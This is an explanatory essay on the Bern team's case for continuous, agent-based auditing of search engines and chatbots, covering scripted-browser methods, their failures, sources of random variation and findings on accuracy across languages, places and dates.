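# Mykola Makhortykh's case for continuous, agent-based auditing of AI and search systems

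## How virtual agents audit a search engine

Mykola Makhortykh, a communication researcher at the University of Bern, studies how search engines, recommender systems and chatbots affect what people learn about politics and history. His university profile, *Dr. Mykola Makhortykh*, lists degrees in history, archaeology and computer science, and a doctorate from Amsterdam on online platforms and the memory of the Second World War in Eastern Europe. It also lists a lectureship on how algorithms and AI affect the memory of the Holocaust.

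Much of this work relies on algorithm audits, which are outside tests of what a search engine, chatbot or similar system gives its users, done to judge the system's effects. Auditors usually cannot see the company's code or logs, so they send in questions, record the results and compare them. Researchers call an audit of a chatbot an AI audit, but it works the same way.

With Aleksandra Urman, Roberto Ulloa, Maryna Sydorova, Elizaveta Kuznetsova and others, Makhortykh has used audits to argue that these systems need checking again and again. In outline:

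1. The same question, asked under the same conditions, can get different answers by chance.
2. Answers also vary with the language of the question and the location of the person asking.
3. Answers change over time.
4. Companies disclose too little for outsiders to check any of this without testing the products themselves.

Thus independent researchers should test these products repeatedly, and ideally without stopping.

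The argument is drawn from several papers, and combining them makes it look more complete than it is in any one of them. Makhortykh, Urman and Ulloa (2020), in *How search engines disseminate information about COVID-19*, reported random variation in search results for "coronavirus" and complained that nobody outside the companies knew the reasons for it. Makhortykh, Sydorova and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic lies*, found chance variation in chatbots too, and asked for "constant monitoring". Makhortykh, Baghumyan and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs as information warriors*, compared chatbot answers across three languages and two dates. Ulloa, Makhortykh and Urman (2022), in *Scaling up search engine audits*, called for long-term monitoring of search engines and explained how the team's audits work. The team has run a series of separate audits, some of them repeated, but it recommends continuous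 monitoring, meaning automatic questioning at short, regular intervals with no planned end.

### Three ways to collect the evidence

An auditor who wants to know what Google shows people has roughly three options, which Ulloa and colleagues compare.

The simplest method is to use an application programming interface (API), a channel through which a program requests data directly from the provider. The data arrive clean, and the auditor decides what to ask and when. But an API involves no browser, scrolling or clicking, so the auditor can't learn how these affect the results. Worse, a search engine's API sometimes returns different results from its public web page.

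Alternatively, volunteers can install a browser extension that records their searches. This captures real people with real histories, but the auditor loses most of the control over how the searches are run. Volunteers search at different times, from different places and with different histories, so when two of them see different results, the auditor cannot easily tell why. The auditor also has to find a varied group of people who are willing to be monitored.

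The Bern team mostly uses virtual agents to audit search engines. A virtual agent is a scripted web browser that imitates a person using a site and records what appears. It is not an AI agent, because no language model makes any decisions. The auditor sets the query, language, browser, location and clock time, and can run hundreds of identical copies. In a literature review that Ulloa and colleagues cite, 12 of the 62 algorithm audits used this method, and they usually described only briefly how the agents worked.

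### The routine, step by step

Ulloa and colleagues rented virtual machines from Amazon's cloud service in up to six regions. Each machine ran Firefox and Chrome, and each browser carried two extensions, WebBot and WebTrack. WebBot runs the searches. WebTrack, which the team already had for recording human volunteers, copies the full code of every page the browser visits and sends it to a central server. A browser with both extensions counts as one agent, so each machine holds two. The machine's region sets its agents' location, so auditors can study the effect of location by running the same queries from several regions and comparing the results.

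WebBot clears the browser's cookies, cache, browsing history, stored form data and passwords before it starts and again after every query. This prevents the search engine from personalising results based on the agent's past behaviour, and it keeps one query from affecting the next. Because the cookies are gone, many searches start with a cookie-consent banner, which WebBot has to deal with first.

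The agent then opens the search engine's home page and waits for the start of the next minute. It types the query, clicks the search button, scrolls to the bottom and moves on to the next page. On Google it goes through five pages of text results, then turns to news, images and videos, aiming for 50 results in each category. It scrolls because some result pages load more items only when the visitor reaches the bottom. Every agent follows the same routine, which also keeps behaviour constant as far as the different page designs allow.

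One round takes less than four minutes, and all agents start a new one together every seven minutes. This shared start is probably the most important control in the design. Results for a breaking story can change quickly, so two agents that search an hour apart might get different results only because the news has changed. Searching in the same minute mostly rules this out. The spare time before the next round lets slow machines catch up. After six and a quarter minutes, WebBot checks that the browser is clean and back at a starting page.

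From early 2021 the agents also rotated between search engines. With two engines and four queries, for example, one machine sends the first and third queries to Google and the second and fourth to Bing, while another machine does the reverse. Together they cover every combination, and each query reaches both engines at the same moment. Rotation also makes blocking less likely, because each internet address sends fewer requests to any one engine. If a machine breaks, the auditors lose a little data for every engine rather than a lot for one. And because no engine always receives its queries from the same addresses, the auditors are less likely to mistake an effect of the address for an effect of the engine.

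None of these steps removes random variation, and the auditors do not want them to. Agents that search in the same minute with the same query, language, region, browser and history should receive identical pages. If they do not, the cause is either chance or a factor the researchers have not thought of, and the design cannot fully separate the two. For example, a company could be testing a new ranking on only some internet addresses. The distinction hardly matters to the person searching, who did nothing to cause the difference in either case.

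### Fifteen collections and what went wrong

Between February 2020 and May 2021, the team ran 15 data collections with this system. Each involved 20 to 720 agents in one to six regions and 3 to 285 queries. Most submitted each query to the engines once. Five repeated earlier collections after gaps of five days to eight months.

The closest any of them came to continuous monitoring was a run that began on 4 November 2020, around the US presidential election. Twenty agents each cycled through searches for "Donald Trump", "Joe Biden" and "US elections" 330 times. Each search took seven minutes, so the agents repeated each query about every 21 minutes for nearly five days.

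Ulloa and colleagues measure success as coverage: of the agents assigned to a given condition, the share that brought back at least one page of results. Coverage was usually above 80% and often close to complete. This is a lenient test, since an agent that fetched one page out of five passes it. A stricter figure is also good, though. About 92% of the relevant data came from searches in which the agent collected exactly the intended number of pages. (That is a share of what arrived, so it leaves out agents that returned nothing.)

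The gaps had several causes, the worst of which was the Russian search engine Yandex. It allows only a few searches from one internet address before it shows a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out automated visitors. For *Auditing Source Diversity Bias in Video Search Results Using Virtual Agents*, Urman, Makhortykh and Ulloa (2021) sent 34 agents to Yandex in February 2020. On average 17 finished, compared with 33 on Google. The team left Yandex out of its two collections in November 2020. Later tests showed that Yandex blocked text and news searches but allowed image and video searches, so the programmers made WebBot skip ahead whenever a CAPTCHA appeared. In the end they collected only the first page of Yandex's text and news results.

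Google detected the agents too, more often in Chrome than in Firefox, which left gaps in the early data. On 18 March 2021, 720 agents uploaded pages faster than the team's server could accept them. Each round runs from text to video, so the losses grew towards the video end. The long election run used only one machine for each combination of region and engine, so when a machine crashed and did not recover, all later data for that combination was missing.

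The script also needs maintenance, because search engines change their page layouts without warning and any change can break it. Ulloa and colleagues think it practically impossible to build a ready-made tool that keeps working, and advise testing and adjusting the software before each new collection. They save the whole page and extract the results afterwards, so that a new layout does not also ruin the archive. Automatic query correction can also cause errors. One search engine changed the Spanish query "protesta" to "protestant", apparently because of the agent's location, and the agent collected results for the wrong word.

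These problems are nuisances in a single audit but more serious in the long-term monitoring that the same paper recommends. Somebody has to repair the system after every redesign, and the companies under audit can disrupt it by tightening their bot detection, whether or not they are targeting auditors. Ulloa and colleagues cite their most complete collection, from 17 March 2021, as a sign that the system could support long-term monitoring. In that collection, 360 agents gathered some 3,170 pages every seven minutes. But they ran through its 41 queries only once, which should have taken about five hours. This is good evidence that the system can handle the scale, but the evidence that it can keep running for longer comes from the five-day election run, which was fragile.

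Later work used the method again. For the 2023 Swiss federal elections, Rohrbach, Makhortykh and Sydorova (2025), in *Campaigning through the lens of Google*, used 120 machines with Zürich addresses and two agents on each. The agents searched Google for the names of all 5,883 candidates on 1 October and again on 17 October. This time, both agents on each machine ran Firefox and closed the browser after every query.

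### The default user

Ulloa and colleagues acknowledge that their agent imitates a "default user" who tries to browse anonymously and has no browsing history. Few people search like that. If engines tailor results to individuals, the agent may be shown results that hardly any real person gets.

How serious this is depends on how much platforms tailor their results, and the earlier studies that Ulloa and colleagues review reached different conclusions. Hannak and colleagues tested a range of user traits on Google and found that only browsing history and location significantly affected results. Virtual agents control location but delete history, which removes one of those two factors. Haim and colleagues gave four agents different lifestyles and media habits, and only 2.5% of the Google News results they collected were exclusive to particular agents. Hussein and colleagues found that an agent's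 watch history changed what YouTube showed it on misinformation topics. The size of the problem therefore seems to differ between products, and an auditor cannot assume it is negligible.

The agents also behave differently from real users. They scroll by script and never linger over a headline. Search engines may ignore lingering, but the paper concedes that nobody can be certain without testing it, because the source code is closed. It suggests tracking real users more closely to make the agents more lifelike, and running new comparisons between agents, APIs and volunteers' data.

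The objection weakens some conclusions more than others. If identical agents without a history get different results in the same minute, the missing history cannot explain the difference, so there is random variation. Claims about what the public saw are less certain. Rohrbach and colleagues found that patterns in Google's results about candidates helped predict how those candidates did at the polls, but those results came from 240 browsers with no history, and Swiss voters may have seen different ones.

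In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) tried to narrow the gap by using a language model instead of a script to make each account's choices. They ran 1,120 accounts on the social network X for 24 days after the 2024 US election. Each account followed one of 14 personas, which the researchers built from census data and a survey-based typology of political views. The model read each post and decided, in character, whether to like it, follow its author, read the replies or move on. Among accounts with the same persona, the researchers varied the age, gender or location shown to X, to see how the platform responded to that one signal while behaviour stayed the same.

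Averaged over all personas, these signals made almost no difference. They did matter within particular personas, but in opposite directions, which an audit with a single default user could easily have missed. One weakness of the method is that language models play the personas, not people. The researchers answer that any quirks of the model cancel out when they compare accounts with the same persona. That seems right for the effect of age or location, but it does not make the feeds representative of what real users see.

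### From search engines to chatbots

When the team turned to chatbots in 2023, it went back to manual work. Four people typed in the questions for the October 2023 audit, and Makhortykh and colleagues also collected their May 2024 answers by hand. They kept what they could of the earlier design by starting a new chat for every question and using internet addresses from the university's network. They collected all answers "around the same time", which is much less exact than the same minute.

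The stated reason is that some of the chatbots had no API. This is slightly puzzling, because WebBot worked through the web page and never needed one. The papers do not explain why a scripted browser would not have worked for chatbots too. Makhortykh's chatbot work stayed small-scale for some time. *LLMs grooming or data voids* (2025), which he co-authored, also describes its analysis of chatbots citing Kremlin-linked websites as small-scale.

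By then somebody had shown that a scripted browser could do the job. AI Forensics is a non-profit organisation that investigates large online platforms, and in 2024 it built an automated system for questioning Microsoft Copilot. AI Forensics' *Algorithmic Auditing of LLM-based search engines (AALLM)* (2024) describes four linked programs:

- A prompt generator takes question templates with blanks in them, fills the blanks with, say, the names of political parties, and translates the results. In its first use, 119 templates and 512 names and topics became 11,164 prompts across five countries and five languages.
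- An orchestrator sends the prompts out and keeps track of how many answers each one still needs. It can also repeat the whole set at a fixed interval.
- A scraping module drives a browser, enters each prompt into Copilot's web page and stores the conversation.
- A proxy router passes the traffic through servers in different countries, so that a question about a Dutch election can come from a Dutch address.

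This is the virtual-agent design applied to a chatbot. Continuous monitoring would need the option to repeat at intervals, though the studies that AI Forensics lists from 2024 are again separate investigations. One of them found that Copilot's safeguards on election questions activated for 90% of English prompts and 28% of German ones. Typing the prompts for that comparison by hand would have taken a very long time. People still had to read and label the answers, and AI Forensics recommends that a second person review each label. With thousands of answers per round, reading them may well become the bottleneck.

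Auditors have also tried bypassing the web page. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) explains that a program can query a copy of a chatbot faster, and probably more cheaply, than a person can question the real one. But the copy may behave differently, so the paper recommends that auditors run at least a small manual check.

To measure how well an API can stand in for the real product, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, sent identical questions to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through their APIs and through their web pages. On average the APIs scored 3.4 percentage points higher on accuracy, and their answers to repeated questions were somewhat more consistent. If the Bern team had been able to use APIs for every chatbot in 2023, it might have slightly overestimated the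 accuracy of the answers users received, and perhaps underestimated random variation.

Wang and colleagues released the tool they used for the web pages and intend it for continuous monitoring. It uses familiar controls. Every trial starts with a fresh browser profile and every question with a new chat, with memory and chat history turned off. The tool holds all sessions until every one is ready, so the prompts go out within seconds of one another. Provider limits and bot detection remain a constraint, and to stay within them the researchers capped themselves at 150 queries per three hours. At that rate, running AI Forensics' 11,164 prompts once in a single queue would take more than nine days.

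Other researchers now use much the same design to audit search engines and language models together. For *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models* (2026), a team sent bots to four search engines and two language models before the European Parliament and US elections. The team used a fresh browser for each query and varied the browser language and location.

Audits that need user accounts cannot yet be fully automated. *FORGETMENOT* (2026) studies what chatbots remember about their users. A default user cannot show this, and the APIs did not offer long-term memory, so the study used a crawler with logged-in accounts. The crawler opens chats, submits prompts and records replies unattended, but a person must first log in to each account, solve the CAPTCHA and complete the two-factor check.

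## Why one query is not enough

The argument for repeated audits starts with random variation in the systems' answers. An auditor who asks only once may mistake an unusual answer for the usual one, or miss an error that other users see.

### Where random variation comes from

It is uncertain why search engines vary their results. In *How search engines disseminate information about COVID-19*, the Bern team suggests that a company may shuffle results to give less prominent sources a chance to be seen, or may test rankings on its users to learn which one satisfies them best and earns the most from advertising. The data give some support to the second explanation, because results for "coronavirus", then a new topic, varied more than results for "US elections", and a company has more to learn from experimenting on a new topic. But a new topic also brings many new pages, and if a company's servers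 do not all update at the same moment, two identical searches could return different results without any experiment.

The cause of the variation is clearer for chatbots. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score for every possible next token, turns the scores into probabilities and draws a token at random using those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. In *The Dice Roll Method*, Žatuchin (2026) gives the probability of a token with score z as proportional to exp(z/T), where T is the temperature.

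Suppose that at temperature 1 the next word is "No" with a probability of 75% and "Yes" with 25%, or odds of 3 to 1. Halving the temperature squares the odds to 9 to 1, so "No" comes up 90% of the time. Doubling the temperature from 1 takes the square root of the original odds, so "No" comes up about 63% of the time. Every token also affects the ones after it, so a single early "Yes" can lead to a whole paragraph defending it.

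Users of a chatbot's web page cannot see its temperature setting. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *Additional methodological details*, found a documented default of 1 for the APIs of ChatGPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the web versions may use a different value. Even programmers cannot choose the temperature on some newer models. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (2026) reports that Amazon's cloud service rejected the setting as deprecated for Claude Opus 4.8. A temperature of zero, at which the model should always choose the most likely token, still does not guarantee identical answers. Žatuchin cites work that traces the remaining variation to rounding in the arithmetic and to how servers batch requests.

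Web search adds another source of variation. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) distinguishes the random selection of tokens from changes in the material the model receives, such as retrieved web pages. If a chatbot finds different pages the second time a user types the same question, the model is answering from different input.

### "Coronavirus" on six search engines

On 26 February 2020, two weeks before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic, the Bern team sent 200 virtual agents to Baidu, Bing, DuckDuckGo, Google, Yahoo and Yandex. Each engine got 32 or 33 agents, split between Chrome and Firefox. The agents searched for "coronavirus" in English, Russian and Chinese, and each collected about 50 results per query.

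The team compared every pair of agents with two measures. One is the Jaccard index, which is the number of results that two lists share divided by the number of distinct results across both. For example, the lists A, B, C, D and A, C, B, E share three of five distinct results, so their index is 3/5, or 0.6. The order of the results does not affect the index.

Rank-biased overlap (RBO) takes order into account and gives the top results more weight. It is based on the share of results that the two lists have in common at each depth, starting with the first result, then the first two, then the first three, and so on. In the example the shares are 1, 1/2, 1 and 3/4. RBO is a weighted average of these shares, in which each depth's weight is a fixed fraction, p, of the previous depth's weight. With p = 0.8, one of the two values the team used, and assuming the share stays at 3/4 further down, the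 example scores about 0.79. If the second list were E, A, B, C instead, the Jaccard index would still be 0.6, but RBO would drop to about 0.55 because the lists would have different top results.

Google and Bing each gave the agents much the same top ten results, with variation mainly further down. DuckDuckGo and Yandex also randomised the top ten, though on DuckDuckGo the strong shuffling appeared only in Chrome. Yahoo and Baidu returned largely the same top ten in varying order. Personalisation is especially unlikely to explain the variation on DuckDuckGo, which says it does not use personal data to tailor results.

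People rarely look beyond the first few results, so the order of results largely determines what they read. If that order is random, the authors argue, access to reliable information is "simply a matter of luck".

The data support a narrower conclusion, because the team sorted sources by type only for the 20 results that each engine returned most often in English across all its agents. It did not check whether some agents got less reliable pages than others on the same engine. Two people who see the World Health Organization and CNN in opposite order are about equally well served. The worry that chance gives some users less reliable pages is most plausible for Yandex, which shuffled its top ten and whose most frequent results included an alternative-media site called coronavirusleaks.com. On Google, chance mostly affected results that few people reach.

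### Twenty-eight questions about the war in Ukraine

For *Stochastic lies*, the team tested Google Bard, Bing Chat and Perplexity in October 2023 with 28 questions, each about a common Kremlin narrative on the war in Ukraine. For each question, three of the authors agreed on an expert baseline, the answer they would count as correct. Four people each ran the whole list through all three chatbots, which made four instances of each chatbot and 336 answers in total. Bard has since become Gemini, and Bing Chat has become Copilot. The free version of Perplexity ran on GPT-3.5 at the time.

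On average over four instances, 73% of Bard's answers fully agreed with the baseline, compared with 64% of Perplexity's and 56% of Bing Chat's. The answers often differed between instances. One Bard instance's answer denied that Ukraine had committed genocide in Donbas, while another's presented it as a realistic possibility.

The team measured disagreement between instances with Hamming loss, which here is the share of questions on which two instances received different scores. Two Perplexity instances differed on 1 of 28 questions (reported as 3%), and two Bing Chat instances differed on 15 (reported as 53%).

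The second figure, 53%, is about what you would expect if the two Bing Chat instances' scores were unrelated. With 56% of answers correct, unrelated scores should differ on between 49% and 60% of the questions, depending on how the remaining answers split between partly and wholly wrong. So knowing one instance's score on a question was almost no help in predicting the other's. But this was the largest difference among 18 pairs (four instances make six pairs per chatbot), and the most similar pair of Bard instances differed on only 10% of questions. All three chatbots also consistently rejected the claims that Nazis rule Ukraine and that Ukraine staged the Bucha massacre.

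### What a difference in score means

The 53% counts any difference in how answers were scored, not only cases where one user got a true answer and another a false one. The scale in Makhortykh, Sydorova and colleagues' *Codebook* (2024) includes correct, partially correct and incorrect, plus a separate mark for answers that were missing, irrelevant or in the wrong language. A change from correct to partially correct adds as much to the Hamming loss as a change from correct to incorrect. Missing answers can't explain much of the 53%, since there were apparently only five among the 336, but partially correct ones might explain a good deal.

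The same problem affects the accuracy figures. Between 27% and 44% of answers did not fully agree with the baseline. The paper's conclusion that these answers "essentially propagate false information" is too strong for those that were partly right.

Some of the baselines are also open to dispute, as the full list in Makhortykh, Sydorova and colleagues' *Chatbot prompts and corresponding baselines* (2024) makes clear:

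- For Russian soldiers killed up to August 2023, the baseline is 120,000 to 240,000. The team combined an American estimate with a Ukrainian one. Chatbots gave figures from 34,000 to 300,000, and one that reported only individually confirmed deaths would have counted as wrong.
- For the start of the war, an answer that gives only 2022 is false. One that mentions 2014 and 2022 as separate events is partly true, and one that presents 2022 as a consequence of 2014 is true. Many people use "the war in Ukraine" to mean the full-scale invasion, so a small change in wording could move an answer across the whole scale.
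- For "Are there US biolabs in Ukraine?", the baseline is "Yes", because the United States supports laboratories there, though not for weapons. A chatbot that answered "No" in order to reject the Russian weapons story would have scored as incorrect.

Six of the 28 baselines also cite sources dated 2024, after the audit. The team may well have decided on the answers earlier and updated the references, but readers cannot tell from the list.

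The authors anticipated part of this. They say they included only questions with a clear baseline, each backed by an authoritative source. They also acknowledge that experts disagree on the number of Russian deaths, and that chatbots often give answers that don't fit a yes-or-no baseline.

These objections weaken the accuracy figures more than they weaken the finding of random variation. Coders who apply even a poor standard consistently will give identical answers the same score, and these coders were mostly consistent. On a sample that both scored, their agreement on accuracy was 0.78 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, and they settled their disagreements by discussion. The coding may still account for a few of the differences between instances. But the two Perplexity instances that differed on only one question suggest that the coding alone did not produce large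 differences.

Personalisation is harder to rule out. Each person ran one instance of each chatbot, so differences between instances could also have come from the users' different computers and perhaps their different histories. The authors point to the new chats, the shared university network and the little evidence at the time that chatbots personalised their answers. They also chose long-established narratives so that the news would not change the right answer between sessions. They concede that they could not fully isolate the effect of personalisation. Having each person run the list twice would have helped by showing how much the answers varied for the same user.

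### Random variation in current chatbots

Makhortykh and others used the same measure in April 2025 for *LLMs grooming or data voids*. They put 13 questions about Kremlin claims to four instances of each chatbot in Bern and four in Manchester. On average, two instances of ChatGPT-4o, Copilot or Grok-2 differed on 3–4% of questions, and two instances of Gemini 2.5 Flash on 17%. The researchers contrast this with the earlier 53% and suggest that the models may have improved, but note that the questions were different.

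The contrast exaggerates the improvement because it compares an average with a maximum. *Heatmaps for supporting disinformation and Pravda links* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) gives maximum figures of 8% for the first three chatbots (1 question of 13) and 38% for Gemini (5 of 13). The scoring had also become coarser, since each prompt demanded a yes or a no and the coders recorded only whether the answer supported the false claim. Copilot looks far steadier than its predecessor, Bing Chat, but Gemini was still unreliable on a minority of questions.

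More recent tests of closed questions also find fairly little variation. In July 2026, researchers ran one model twice on *AusClinBench* (2026), a benchmark on Australian clinical policy, and the two runs agreed on 276 of 284 items. Vasilyev (2026), in *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, asked chatbots to rate the long-term effects of 40 US presidential actions from −5 to +5. He ran the identical prompt twice, back to back, on the ordinary chat pages every day for 30 days, which avoids the problem of four different typists. One run rated an action positive and the other rated it negative in under 1% of cases for the Claude models, 2.3% for Mistral and almost 4% for Gemini.

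For *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026), researchers asked 15 questions about bird flu 30 times each and found the answers highly consistent. They compared the answers' meanings using a language model's numerical representation of each one. This may be a lenient test, since two long answers can be almost the same and still differ on one important fact.

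Chatbots' answers to the same open question vary. For *Ask Again*, Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer (2026) collected 60,000 answers from the web versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity in July 2026. They used 200 questions that call for a list, such as products or warning signs, and asked each one 50 times per chatbot and country without logging in. Two answers to the same question had an average Jaccard index of 0.60 and an RBO of 0.69, and they put a different item first 32% of the time. This affects which product or treatment a user reads about first, though it is not an error rate, because different items can be equally good answers.

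The sources behind the answers vary even more. In *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran each of 100 queries twice at the same time and measured how much the retrieved web pages overlapped. The Jaccard index was 0.78 for ordinary Google results, 0.66 for the AI summaries that Google places above them, and 0.46 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Ordinary search, the subject of the 2020 audit, still varies, but less than the AI products that now compete with it. However, *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), an audit of AI search on Reddit, reports that identical queries often retrieved substantially different sources while the answers stayed similar in wording.

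How much an answer varies depends mostly on the individual question. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues found that differences between questions accounted for about two thirds of the variation in stability, while topic, chatbot and country together accounted for less than 5%. Questions the researchers wrote themselves got more stable answers than questions from existing collections, including one of real chatbot conversations. If this holds more widely, audits that use expert-written questions, like the Bern team's, may underestimate the random variation that ordinary users see.

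### How many repetitions are enough

Suppose a chatbot answers a certain question wrongly a quarter of the time. A single query misses the error with a probability of 0.75. Four independent queries all miss it with a probability of 0.75⁴, or about 32%. So an audit with four instances, like the one in 2023, would have roughly a one-in-three chance of giving this question a clean record. For a 95% chance of seeing the error at least once, the auditor needs 11 queries. Rarer errors take many more:

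| Share of answers that are wrong | Chance that four queries all miss the error | Queries needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6% | 5 |
| 25% | 32% | 11 |
| 10% | 66% | 29 |
| 5% | 81% | 59 |

The calculation assumes that the queries are independent. If a company stores an answer and serves it again, repeating the query adds less information than the table implies.

Seeing an error is also easier than measuring how common it is. If one answer in four is wrong, the 95% confidence interval for the true error rate runs from about 1% to 81%. Four instances are therefore enough to show that answers vary, but they give only a very rough estimate of how often a particular question gets a wrong answer.

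Published advice on the number of runs comes mostly from marketing, where companies want to know how often chatbots mention their brands. In *Don't Measure Once*, Schulte (who is affiliated with a company, Aurora Intelligence), Bleeker and Kaufmann (2026) recommend seven or eight runs, based on how quickly the uncertainty about a brand's appearance rate shrinks. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues tested that number on a different task, finding the item that a chatbot most often puts first. Eight runs were almost always enough when one item was well ahead. When the top two were close, eight runs gave the right answer only about half the time, and 25 runs did so only 60% of the time.

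Žatuchin, who also has a commercial interest in such audits, now advises against any fixed number of runs. An earlier version of his paper recommended fixed numbers, but he withdrew them after finding that they rested on synthetic data. He now suggests running a small pilot and setting the number of runs at four times the variance between repeated answers, divided by the variance between the questions being compared. Across 250 very different questions about brands, one or two runs were enough to tell the questions apart. For five versions of a single question, he could not determine a number from the data.

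*FIGS* (2026), which tests whether chatbots tell users what they want to hear, found a similar pattern. Two runs of the same scenario got different pass-or-fail verdicts 29% of the time, but the overall failure rates barely changed because the random differences largely cancelled out over many scenarios. For the same reason, the Bern team's figures for a whole chatbot, each based on 112 answers, are more reliable than its findings about any one question.

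An auditor concerned with particular falsehoods still has to repeat particular questions. To have a 95% chance of catching an error that occurs in 5% of answers to a given question, the 2023 audit would have needed 59 instances of each chatbot. That would have meant collecting 4,956 answers instead of 336, which is a lot of work for four people entering questions by hand.

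## Why one audit is not enough

If a chatbot's answers varied only by chance, a researcher could account for this in a single audit by asking each question many times. The case for repeating the audit, and for testing in several languages and places, depends on the other premises, that answers change over time and differ by language and location.

### The same questions seven months apart

Makhortykh and colleagues' main evidence on chatbots comes from a comparison in *LLMs as information warriors*. They reused the 28 questions and three chatbots from *Stochastic lies*, asking each question in English, Ukrainian and Russian in October 2023 and again in May 2024, and collected 504 answers. Between the two dates, Google replaced Bard with Gemini, which runs on a different language model. Perplexity and Microsoft's chatbot, by then called Copilot, remained largely the same products. All three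 have changed again since, so the figures no longer describe the current products, but they still show how much chatbot answers can change in seven months.

The table gives the share of answers that fully matched the expert baseline.

| Chatbot | Language | October 2023 | May 2024 | Change (points) | Rough standard error of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | English | 61% | 96% | +35 | 10 |
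| Perplexity | Ukrainian | 64% | 89% | +25 | 11 |
| Perplexity | Russian | 4% | 82% | +78 | 8 |
| Bard, then Gemini | English | 64% | 75% | +11 | 12 |
| Bard, then Gemini | Ukrainian | 96% | 61% | −35 | 10 |
| Bard, then Gemini | Russian | 56% | 25% | −31 | 12 |
| Copilot | English | 46% | 64% | +18 | 13 |
| Copilot | Ukrainian | 64% | 54% | −10 | 13 |
| Copilot | Russian | 46% | 57% | +11 | 13 |

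The last column matters because the team asked each question only once per chatbot, language and date. Any difference between the dates therefore mixes real change with random variation, which the authors acknowledge they did not examine here. The standard error of the change is roughly √[p₁(1−p₁)/28 + p₂(1−p₂)/28], where p₁ and p₂ are the two shares. For Perplexity in English this is about 10 points, so its 35-point rise is three and a half standard errors, and chance is a poor explanation. For Copilot in English the standard error is 13 points, so a chatbot that had not changed would show a gap of 18 points or more about one time in six.

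This is only a rough guide. The formula probably overstates the error, because the team reused the same questions and chatbots answer some of them the same way every time. But the table contains nine comparisons, so a change of about two and a half standard errors, like Google's fall in Russian, is weaker evidence than it would be if it were the only comparison.

*Stochastic lies* provides another check on the English figures. In the same month, October 2023, the team ran the 28 questions four times on each chatbot. The averages were 56% for Bing Chat (now Copilot), 73% for Bard and 64% for Perplexity. Measured from those averages, Copilot's rise shrinks from 18 points to 8 and Google's from 11 to 2, while Perplexity's is still 32. Much of the English improvement for Copilot and Google may therefore be due to an unlucky first run.

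### Refusals and wrong answers

The chatbots also left more questions unanswered in 2024, either by refusing explicitly or by giving irrelevant replies. In English, only Microsoft's chatbot had left any questions unanswered in 2023. By May 2024 all three did, from 4% of questions for Perplexity to 25% for Copilot. Neither Gemini nor Copilot gave a relevant answer in English on whether Putin is responsible for war crimes in Ukraine. In Ukrainian, Google's chatbot answered every question in 2023 but left 21% unanswered in 2024.

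A fall in accuracy can therefore come from more refusals, which at least let users know to look elsewhere, or from worse answers. In Ukrainian, Google's chatbot went from 27 correct answers to 17, and refusals could account for six of the ten it lost. In Russian, it lost eight or nine correct answers but left only about two more questions unanswered, so most of the fall came from worse answers. For instance, Bard had rejected the claim that the Azov regiment consists only of Nazis, while Gemini often replied to such questions that no definitive answer was possible.

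Perplexity's share of correct answers in Russian rose from 4% to 82%, but this mostly reflects a repaired fault. In 2023 it had trouble generating Russian at all and gave no proper answer to 24 of the 28 questions (86%). One of the other four answers was correct, but four answers are too few to judge how reliable Perplexity was when it did answer in Russian.

Accuracy was lowest in Russian overall, and for Gemini the gap between English and Russian was 50 points. The language with the most accurate answers changed from Ukrainian for Bard to English for Gemini. Advising Ukrainians to ask in their own language, based on a 2023 test of Bard, would have been poor advice by May 2024.

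### Search results that stayed put

Some of the team's search audits found much less change. For *Where the Earth is flat and 9/11 is an inside job* (2021), Urman, Makhortykh and colleagues sent virtual agents to five search engines in March 2021 and again in May. The agents searched from Ohio, California and London for six terms, including "flat earth", "qanon" and "george soros". Two coders then classified all 375 distinct pages from the first-page results by whether they promoted or debunked a conspiracy theory.

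The pattern was much the same on both dates and in all three places. Yandex showed the most conspiracy-promoting pages. For "flat earth" and "illuminati", such pages made up between a quarter and a half of the results on Bing, DuckDuckGo and Yahoo. Google showed none, except for a small share for "new world order" in May at the two American locations. An audit in March alone would have found none on Google for any of the six searches, but its main conclusion would still have been right.

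This is evidence against the idea that every audit quickly goes out of date, though it covers only seven weeks and one language. Urman and colleagues acknowledge that the two rounds were close together and that tracing long-term changes will need other infrastructure.

*Algorithmically Curated Lies*, by Kuznetsova, Makhortykh and colleagues, varied language, location and time in a single study of search results about the false story that American-funded laboratories in Ukraine were developing biological weapons. In June 2022, 84 agents in Paris, Frankfurt and Zurich searched for "ukraine biolabs" in four languages on Google, Bing and Yandex, every morning and evening for two days.

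Language made by far the clearest difference on Google. About 64% of results for the Russian query promoted the false story, compared with 10% to 22% for the German, English and Ukrainian queries. Location mattered little. The odds of a result promoting the story rather than debunking it were 11% higher for searches from Germany than from Switzerland, and even that difference may depend on a few pages, since the almost 16,000 results contained only 381 distinct pages.

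The share of results promoting the story changed substantially over time in only one of the twelve combinations of engine and language. On Yandex in Ukrainian, it fell within two days from about 55% to 12.5% in Zurich, 5% in Frankfurt and zero in Paris. Each city had eight to ten Yandex agents and the share fell in all three, so the drop was very unlikely to be chance, and it would have been hard to predict. The study used only one query, so it cannot show how common such changes are.

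### Where the searcher is

Location had more effect in an audit of news about the "Big Lie", the conspiracy theory that fraud decided the 2020 US presidential election. For *Googling the Big Lie*, de León, Makhortykh and colleagues (2024) ran 360 agents on one day in March 2021. The agents, again in Ohio, California and London, entered eleven queries into the news search of Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo. The team kept the twenty results that recurred most often for each query, which removed much of the random variation.

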